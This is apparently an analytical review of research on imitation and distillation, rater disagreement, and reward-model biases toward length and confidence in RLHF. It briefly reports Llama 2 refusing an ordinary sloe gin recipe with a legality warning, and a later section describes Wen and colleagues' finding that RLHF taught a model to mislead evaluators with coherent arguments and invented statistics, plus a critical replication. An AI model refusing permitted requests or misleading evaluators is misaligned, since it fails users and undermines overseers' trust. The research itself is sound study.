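Natural Questions may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers from ChatGPT in the style of the test raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, perhaps partly because it taught the format. But accuracy fell with more imitation data even when the prompt included three worked examples of the expected format, so format probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

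Other groups found that imitation did improve benchmark scores. Besides the gains in mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that ShareGPT training raised LLaMA's MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 23.6% to 60.0%, so the model learned more than tone and layout. However, its score on questions in various languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5. It isn't clear why Gudibande and colleagues found no gain on MMLU. They used 150 million tokens, less than Vicuna's developers did, but training on 184 million tokens was enough to raise the smaller Vicuna's score by nine points.

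Some of these gains may come from models making better use of what they already know. Gudibande and colleagues argue that models acquire most of their knowledge in their original training, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) mainly teaches them to draw on it. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since ShareGPT training added 7 points on MMLU to the 13-billion-parameter model but only 2.6 to the much stronger 65-billion-parameter model.

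In the 2024 revision of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues qualified the abstract's claim that imitation is "a false promise". They concluded that imitation could teach models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but that more imitation data would not close the gap in ability. They also added a test of news summaries, on which broad imitation raised the larger model's score from 27.3 to 30.7, compared with ChatGPT's 39.9.

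Raters do notice the gap under some conditions. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 18 researchers and students clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of a 65-billion-parameter model trained partly on ShareGPT. On the benchmark from Vicuna's developers, Vicuna's win rate was close to GPT-3.5's in the humanities (47.5% versus 53.8%) but far lower in mathematics (18.0% versus 63.8%). Human raters on that benchmark could see reference solutions to some mathematics questions, which would have made wrong answers easier to spot.

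### Learning from stronger models since 2023

Training smaller models on stronger ones' outputs, now usually called *distillation*, has since become a standard method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model, which worked through problems in writing. One with 32 billion parameters did much better on reasoning tests than a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. These tests have checkable answers, so a persuasive style could not have produced the gain.

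Sometimes a model can learn to reason from very little data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that s1-32B, trained on only 1,000 questions with written reasoning, outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. A comparison in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) suggests that more data can still help. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the 1,000 examples solved 87% of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size solved 91%. On the harder AIME, an American school competition, the figures were 37% and 83%.

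These successes are compatible with much of the 2023 critique. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitation worked well for a narrow task with plenty of relevant examples, and mathematical reasoning is narrower than the full range of ChatGPT's abilities. The base models had also improved. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models part of a correct solution and had them finish it. On average, a model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71% of the time, and a model with 4 billion succeeded 92% of the time. This suggests that good examples are more useful to a stronger base model, although it doesn't isolate how well a model learns from a teacher, because a larger model can also solve more problems unaided.

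Reasoning also seems easier to pass on than facts. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a small model learned a way of reasoning from material designed to add no new knowledge. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) proposes that a central benefit of training on long written reasoning is learning to break down a problem and keep a derivation going, which a model can learn even from examples with factual mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar imbalance earlier in training.

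A benchmark that checks only final answers can also miss false content. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after distillation, using a judge with the answer key to check each step of its reasoning. After distillation, the model chose the correct option more often, but the share of steps with factual errors rose by about 16 to 20 percentage points in most types of step. The reasoning was less accurate even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after. Many of the faulty steps named the right class of disease but overstated an association or wrongly ruled out an alternative.

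## Is disagreement about long answers noise or a difference in priorities?

Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B is easier to follow. One rater puts accuracy first and picks A, and another puts clarity first and picks B. They will disagree about every pair like this one, however carefully they read, and neither has made a mistake.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers, and one puts accuracy first while the other puts clarity first. In 50 pairs, one answer is both more accurate and clearer, so the raters agree. In the other 50, they have to choose between accuracy and clarity, so they disagree. They agree half the time, as often as if they had tossed coins, so their kappa is 0.

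Researchers often settle such disagreements by majority vote, as Gudibande and colleagues did with three crowdworkers per pair of answers. That makes sense if the outvoted rater was careless. If the raters wanted different things, the vote only shows which priority was more common among the three.

### How often raters agree

Xu and colleagues hired more than one domain expert in four of their seven fields. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. They argue that how much each quality of an answer should count is subjective, so disagreement does not mean that one of the experts failed. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if experts simply made mistakes.

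The differences in kappa between fields mean little, because each field had only 20 pairs. With two experts, one changed verdict can move kappa by about 0.1. In economics, which had the lowest kappa, ten pairs compared a language model's answer with a Reddit user's. The two experts chose the model's answer in 18 of their 20 judgments, so they must have agreed on at least eight of those pairs.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample, 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three people from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. Two judges agreed on a pair 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

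Either noise or different priorities could produce these numbers. If one report in every pair were better and each rater picked it 83% of the time, noise alone would leave two raters agreeing on about 71% of pairs. The result would be the same if all raters agreed on 57% of pairs and different priorities always split them two to one on the rest.

Agreement was higher in law (0.503) and in science and technology (0.476) than in daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues attribute this to the arts being more subjective. But a claim about a law is also easier to check than a claim about a painting, so raters may have made fewer mistakes in law.

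The procedure affected the agreement too. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question and did not allow ties, which made the choices harder. But they hired only people who matched the researchers' own verdicts on at least 80% of practice pairs. They also told raters that when qualities conflicted, answering the question came first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Giving everyone the same priorities removes some of the disagreement they would otherwise have had.

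### Why 55% agreement is better than chance

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that two experts agreed on which of two reports they preferred only 55.0% of the time when ties were allowed. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to judge reports on 200 computer science research questions. The reports came from six systems that search the literature and write long answers with citations. Two experts each read the same three reports on a question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals according to personal preference, which took each expert 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers then split every ranking into three pairs, for a total of 600.

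The experts' 55% agreement was modest but clearly above chance. An expert could prefer either report or call them equal, so two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time, rather than half the time as with two verdicts. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.33. Chance agreement is somewhat higher if ties are rarer. If 15% of verdicts were ties, it would be 38%, and kappa would be 0.27.

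Much of the disagreement was also mild. The 55.0% agreement rate counts a pair as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues say agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs earn half credit. That can't be right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise the rate to only 77.5%. The 82.9% fits full credit, which would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs and that only one of them declared a tie in about 28%.

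Two other studies also found that most disagreements were partial rather than direct contradictions. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that two people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time and directly contradicted each other 10% of the time.

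When one rater calls two answers tied and another prefers one of them, both may see the same small difference, but the first may think it too small to matter. The disagreement need not come from carelessness or different priorities.

Agreement also depends on which systems researchers compare. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing reports from their highest- and lowest-ranked systems, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing reports from their top two. Hwang and colleagues list other studies of research reports in which agreement ranged from 68% to 84%, but most of those studies compared only three or four systems, so we can't conclude that their raters were more careful.

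### What each expert valued

In two smaller rounds, the experts also rated individual qualities of each report before ranking it. They flagged irrelevant paragraphs, scored how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked whether sources supported five to eight of its central claims. Hwang and colleagues then compared each expert's overall preferences with that expert's own ratings.

The experts seemed to weigh the qualities differently. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and how well the citations supported the claims. Organisation, flow and background information also seemed to matter more to some experts than to others. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from each expert's own idea of a good answer.

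This resembles the constructed case of accuracy against clarity, but the evidence is limited. Each expert rated reports on at most ten questions, and no two experts had the same questions. An expert whose reports happened to have uneven citations would seem to care more about citations. Only one expert rated each report in these rounds, so nobody can tell whether two experts who agreed on a report's relevance, coverage and citations would still have ranked it differently.

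The two rounds differed in how well the experts knew the topics. In one, they picked existing questions in or near their field, and in the other they wrote their own, ideally from their own research. A language model's overall scores for the same reports matched the experts' preferences in 65.0% of pairs on the existing questions but only 57.3% on the experts' own questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model is a better substitute for someone with general knowledge of a field than for a specialist.

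The gap could easily be chance, since the rounds had only 60 and 75 pairs. One of the six systems also changed between rounds. When the experts had written the questions, they and the model agreed less about citation support (53.3%, down from 63.3%) but more about relevance (54.7%, up from 43.3%). Agreement about citation support may have fallen because people who know the literature expect more evidence for a claim.

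A follow-up is more informative because it asked the experts to reconsider. Hwang and colleagues showed them 151 places where they and the model had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, along with any reasoning the model had given. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own only 15% to 17% of the time. They switched more often on nearby topics and called the difference subjective more often on their own questions, a contrast that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004).

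One reading is that people make more mistakes on topics they know less well, and that more of the disagreement among specialists is about priorities. But someone judging an unfamiliar topic may also be right at first and then be swayed by a confident explanation.

### Evidence for different priorities

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, make the broadest case that raters disagree because they want different things. They studied two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which together contain about 22,000 pairs of chatbot replies, each judged by three to five people. Raters disagreed about which reply was better, and at least one felt strongly, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

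Three of the researchers then read 50 of these disputed pairs from each collection and recorded what might have divided the raters. A pair could have several causes:

| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
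| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' errors. In one example, someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply was 356 words long and the other 53. In another, someone asked for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and only one reply mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Reasonable people could prefer either reply in both cases.

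The average preference for longer answers on public leaderboards can also hide differences between voters. On Chatbot Arena, an answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in length beats an equally good rival about 56% of the time. This could mean that every voter leans slightly towards longer answers, or that 56% of voters always want the longer answer and 44% always want the shorter one.

However, the percentages probably overstate the role of priorities. They cover only pairs that raters disagreed about, but replies also differ in length in many pairs on which all raters agree, so length isn't necessarily what divided the raters. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, where a factual error is much harder to spot than a difference of 300 words. Some disputes they attributed to length may have arisen because one rater noticed a mistake and another did not.

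Interviewing raters removes some of the guesswork about why they disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of training, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and their agreement was poor on all eight. Differences between the responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the quality.

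The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. A careless rater would probably not be this consistent. In the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

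Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between clinical philosophies. The evidence for that is strong on this one quality, though the psychiatrists differed in strictness and did not rank the responses in opposite orders. If the stricter psychiatrist had compared pairs of responses, most would have been ties. The researchers also make the wider claim that this psychiatrist saw more potential harm in the responses, which is doubtful. They base it on high harm scores, but they describe 5 as the best score on every scale, so a high score should mean less harm.

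Raters can also disagree because the question leaves something out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed doctors' verdicts on chatbot answers about health. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but real medical ambiguity caused no extra disagreement. The doctors may have filled the gaps with different assumptions about the patient, much as Zhang and colleagues' raters read vague requests differently. If so, a clearer question would remove that disagreement without changing anyone's priorities. However, these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

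### Evidence for noise

Some disagreement between raters can only be error. When two Mechanical Turk workers in a study by Krishna and colleagues disagreed about whether a story supported a clause in its summary, one of them had to be wrong, whatever their priorities.

Raters with the same priorities can disagree because they miss errors. Suppose two raters both put accuracy first, and one answer in each pair contains a mistake. If each rater independently has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake and picks at random otherwise, each will choose the accurate answer 75% of the time, and they will agree on 62.5% of pairs. Someone who saw only their verdicts might conclude that they had different priorities.

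Raters' explanations don't always show whether they disagree because their priorities differ, since people can justify choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the two responses before asking for a justification. Some participants didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. Others also didn't report the swap, but they gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something of it. This weakens any conclusion about priorities that rests on written justifications or interviews, including those from Xu and colleagues' experts and Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists.

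A rater may also have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research, for answers that people make up because someone asked. Such answers don't predict behaviour and aren't consistent over time. Even knowledgeable people can give them on questions they have never considered. The paper argues that ratings probably do reflect a stable preference when one response is clearly better.

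### Do raters agree with themselves?

If two raters disagree because they have different priorities, each should make the same choice when shown the same pair of answers again. Raters who are careless or have no settled preference will often change their choice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

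Suppose each person had a settled preference, and each verdict matched it 80% of the time. A person who judged the same answers twice would then give the same verdict both times in 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). Two people with identical preferences would also agree 68% of the time, slightly below the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues found between raters. Inconsistency on this scale could account for all the disagreement in their data, even if the raters all had the same priorities.

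But there is little reason to think that Lv and colleagues' raters were so inconsistent. With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. The task was also different, since only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant, and people's feelings about that may change from day to day. Some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have called the answers about equal the second time, which is a smaller change than a reversal.

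*SciArena* has better evidence for long answers. Its researchers had scientists judge 400 pairs again after at least two weeks, and had a second scientist from a closely related field judge the same pairs:

| Field | Same person, later | Another expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural science | 94% | 82% |
| Healthcare | 91% | 87% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 96% | 78% |
| Engineering | 93% | 82% |
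| Average | 94% | 82% |

Two scientists agreed with each other 12 points less often than each agreed with their own earlier votes. If random inconsistency were the only problem, the two rates would be about equal, so roughly two thirds of the disagreement between scientists (12 of 18 points) seems to come from lasting differences between them. The gap was largest in the humanities and social sciences, at 18 points, and smallest in healthcare, at 4. Each field had only 100 pairs, but the pattern fits the idea that priorities differ more in the humanities. The scientists may have remembered some of their votes, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

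Disagreement that persists when people rate the same answers again can come from a difference in knowledge rather than priorities. Someone who believes that blood thinners dissolve clots will overlook that mistake today and again in two weeks, so repeating the ratings reveals carelessness but not a gap in knowledge.

### How to tell noise from priorities

Two other tests can help with the cases that repeated ratings leave open. Raters can score each quality separately, or researchers can point out an error and ask for a new verdict. These are the results that each explanation would lead one to expect:

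| Test | Carelessness | An error that one rater missed | Different priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the same pair again | Verdicts change | Verdicts mostly stay the same | Verdicts stay the same |
| Rate each quality separately | Disagreement on many qualities | Disagreement on accuracy | Agreement on the qualities but not on the winner |
| Point out the error and ask again | Some verdicts change | The raters come to agree | The raters still disagree |

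In the constructed case, rating each quality separately would settle the question, because both raters would say that A is more accurate and B is clearer, and they would differ only in which they preferred overall. Real ratings are harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues found signs that a bad first impression lowers the scores for unrelated qualities, so two people who prefer different answers may also rate their accuracy differently. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about the individual qualities because they had different standards for each. In such cases, separate ratings can show where raters disagree but not why.

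When one rater may have missed an error, the most direct test is to point it out. If the rater who chose the faulty answer changes sides, the disagreement came from missing the error. If the rater replies that the error is minor and the explanation is still better, the disagreement is about priorities. Hwang and colleagues' follow-up is close to this, but it compared the experts with a language model instead of with each other, and the model's verdicts were not necessarily right. Researchers could also challenge some verdicts known to be correct, to measure how often people simply give in.

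Three *SciArena* researchers reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community and felt able to judge 133. They considered 74% of those clearly reasonable, 9% wrong, and the other 17% acceptable, though someone could also justify a different vote. By this count, contestable choices were about twice as common as mistakes. But only one reviewer examined each vote, so "wrong" means that one other scientist disagreed.

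### Agreement from a shared bias

All these tests examine disagreement, so they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. Search Arena's voters, for example, favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Two people who voted that way would often agree with each other and would give the same verdict again two weeks later.

Language models can share biases too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two LLM judges from different companies gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Yet each model matched the human verdicts only about 64% of the time. The models may have agreed more often because they judged more carefully than the people or because they had the same biases, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

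Researchers also raise agreement by choosing their raters. Lv and colleagues suspended anyone whose verdicts drifted too far from those the researchers had agreed on beforehand. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six raters and excluded the one who agreed least with the others. That rater may have been careless, but someone who checks claims that the others take on trust would also agree with them less.

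## What do models learn when they are trained on these ratings?

Careless mistakes by different raters tend to cancel out over many votes, but a bias that most raters share remains, and a model trained on their votes can learn to exploit it. When raters want different things, a model trained on their combined votes may write answers that suit few of them.

Suppose that 80% of votes would go to answer A over answer B if everyone voted carefully. Some raters misclick or barely read, so a random share $e$ of the votes come out the wrong way round. If $p$ is the share that careful voting would give A, the observed share is

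$$e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.3$, A gets 62% of the votes and still wins. It would keep its majority at any error rate below one half, so collecting more votes can overcome carelessness. Seven votes would be enough to give A a majority at least 95% of the time if there were no errors, but with them it takes about 45.

Random errors also shrink the difference in reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39, and a 62% preference to only 0.49. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting far from its starting point, so a smaller difference in reward changes its behaviour less, but still in the right direction.

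Now suppose that raters read attentively but score each answer as its accuracy plus a bonus for length. An accurate answer gets 8 points. A longer answer with a mistake gets 7 points for accuracy and 2 for length, so it wins 9 to 8. If these scores are Bradley–Terry strengths, the faulty answer gets 73% of the votes. Most of ten votes might still favour the accurate answer by luck, but most of a thousand almost certainly won't. Whenever the bonus outweighs the difference in accuracy, collecting more votes makes the faulty answer more likely to win. A bonus for a confident tone would have the same effect.

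Raters' preference for a feature such as length can do harm even when it is too small to reverse any vote. Suppose raters add half a point for every 100 extra words, and the answers they compare always differ by at least one point in accuracy but never by more than 100 words in length. The more accurate answer then always wins. But the reward model may still learn the bonus for length, and the language model can then gain a full point by adding 200 words, which is usually easier than getting more facts right.

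Differences in raters' priorities cause another problem. When rating how clearly a chatbot stated its limits, one psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study usually gave a 2 where a colleague gave a 4. Averaging turns these into 3s, which, as Jafari and colleagues point out, reflect neither rater's judgment. Pairwise votes don't solve this. If 60% of raters always prefer the longer answer and 40% always prefer the shorter one, the reward model learns that longer is better, and a model trained hard on it writes long answers for everyone. If the groups are equal in size, the reward model learns nothing about length, even though every rater has a firm preference. More votes can't help, because one reward per answer can't represent two opposite preferences.

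### How much of the reward came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much RLHF relied on length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. The preferences in WebGPT came from paid raters, and those in Stack Exchange came from upvotes. No person chose between the replies in RLCD, because a program prompted a language model to write better and worse ones.

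| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
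| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the share of the reward gain not due to length by grouping answers of similar length from before and after training and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82, but the reward within groups rose by only 0.02. The within-group figure is not very reliable, because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. When the researchers penalised drift from the starting model more heavily, which kept answers shorter, the share not due to length rose to 15.1%. The Stack Exchange figure may be high because the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so the reward could not rise much through length.

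WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores depended on length far more. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most pairs of answers. It was confident mainly when one answer was clearly longer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. This suggests that random error in the ratings can make a bias shared by raters worse in the model. If raters' judgments of accuracy are noisy and hard to predict, a slight but consistent preference for length may be the easiest pattern to learn.

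The length-only reward ignored an answer's content and peaked at a target length. Training with it worked about as well as training with the reward model, but the judges were language models simulating human raters, and these models may themselves favour length. Still, length was not all that mattered to these judges. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers and picked the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so training for length produced more descriptive answers instead of padding.

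Developers can sometimes remove the preference for length from the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat the normally trained model's answers in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the reward model had learned little from those ratings besides length.

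### Does training make models sound more confident?

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive texts, so training on such judgments could make models more assertive without making them more accurate. The researchers found a preliminary sign of this. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality. Cohere had fine-tuned it on preference scores, but no reward model scored new answers during training.

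The two models also differed in size, original training and data, so RLHF may not be the cause. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. Llama 2 was not always assertive. When asked for a sloe gin recipe without any special instruction, it gave no recipe and warned that making the drink at home might be illegal or harmful. Still, Command's results show that an answer can earn a good rating without sounding especially assertive.

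*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct, enough time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage at a normal speed. Evaluators earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

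Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In a separate experiment, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The reward for programming came from passing two simple tests like those students wrote for themselves.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
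| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they did not put in less effort, but 71% of them made more errors after it. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one started in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. After training, the arguments were more coherent, and one included invented statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled evaluators far less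 often.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems with this training. Neither reward model for the question task received the passage, so neither could tell which answer was right. The language model received only the beginning of the passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered with certainty without the missing text. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time. It had no way to become more accurate, so it could increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

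Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it write its argument before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining errors would still fool people.

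Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Many raters do lack the time, and three minutes is not much for a 5,000-token passage. But this doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

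Wen and colleagues' human results still validly measure how those models affected evaluators. They show what can happen when a reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but they probably overestimate the effect of ordinary RLHF, in which a model can also earn rewards by being right. The programming result may be more robust. The software did cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limit the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-check code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

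### Rubrics and LLM judges as rewards

When developers reward checkable results directly, a persuasive tone does not increase the reward. Lv and colleagues say that developers train research systems this way when the answers are short. For long reports, developers often have an LLM judge score each one against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

Raters' preferences can still shape such a reward. Lv and colleagues trained a language model to write a new rubric for every question. An LLM judge scored two reports against each criterion, and the model was rewarded if the report that human raters had preferred scored higher. A smaller part of the reward came from another LLM judge's assessment of the rubric. On new pairs of reports, scores from these rubrics matched the raters' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics from GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general rubric written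 by people, which was no better than guessing.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between two raters as a practical upper bound for this figure and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But the rubrics had to predict the majority vote of three raters, which is less noisy than one rater's choice. If all the disagreement between raters were random error, a perfect judge would match the majority about 92% of the time. The rubrics may therefore have missed more of what raters valued than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

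Training a research system with these rubrics raised its overall score on a benchmark of long reports from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 for GPT-5's rubrics. LLM judges also scored the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that such judges share. The gain is also weak evidence of better factuality, because the benchmark grades comprehensiveness, depth, readability and instruction following. The team had also removed reports with evident factual errors before the raters saw them, so the votes contained little information about accuracy that could shape the rubrics.

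### Do current reward models still favour length and confidence?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one in *One Bias After Another*. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, one of about 171 words and the other padded to about 477. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often whether it is short or padded.

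The older model chose correctly only about half the time when the answers were similar in length, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several recent models instead sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. On a broader set of prompts, one of these recent models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Those longer answers may have been better, so this correlation doesn't prove a bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists length and the number of paragraphs among the biases to correct.

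The preference for confidence was more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some short answers. All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they often scored a plain wrong answer higher. It is reasonable to score a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, but scoring plain wrong answers above hedged ones rewards overconfidence and gives a language model trained on those scores little incentive to express doubt.

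Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by finding and removing the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to length or hedging. The reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, the bias tests used mathematics and quiz questions, and a preference for short answers there may not carry over to open questions that need a full explanation.

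Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the recent reward models and subtracted a penalty for every token. They compared the strongest penalty with none:

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
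| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models give higher scores to the more confident wording that results. Confidence rose only slightly, and the large drop in accuracy may have another cause, such as the model having fewer words in which to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, RLHF changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so training with a current reward model doesn't always make a model overconfident.

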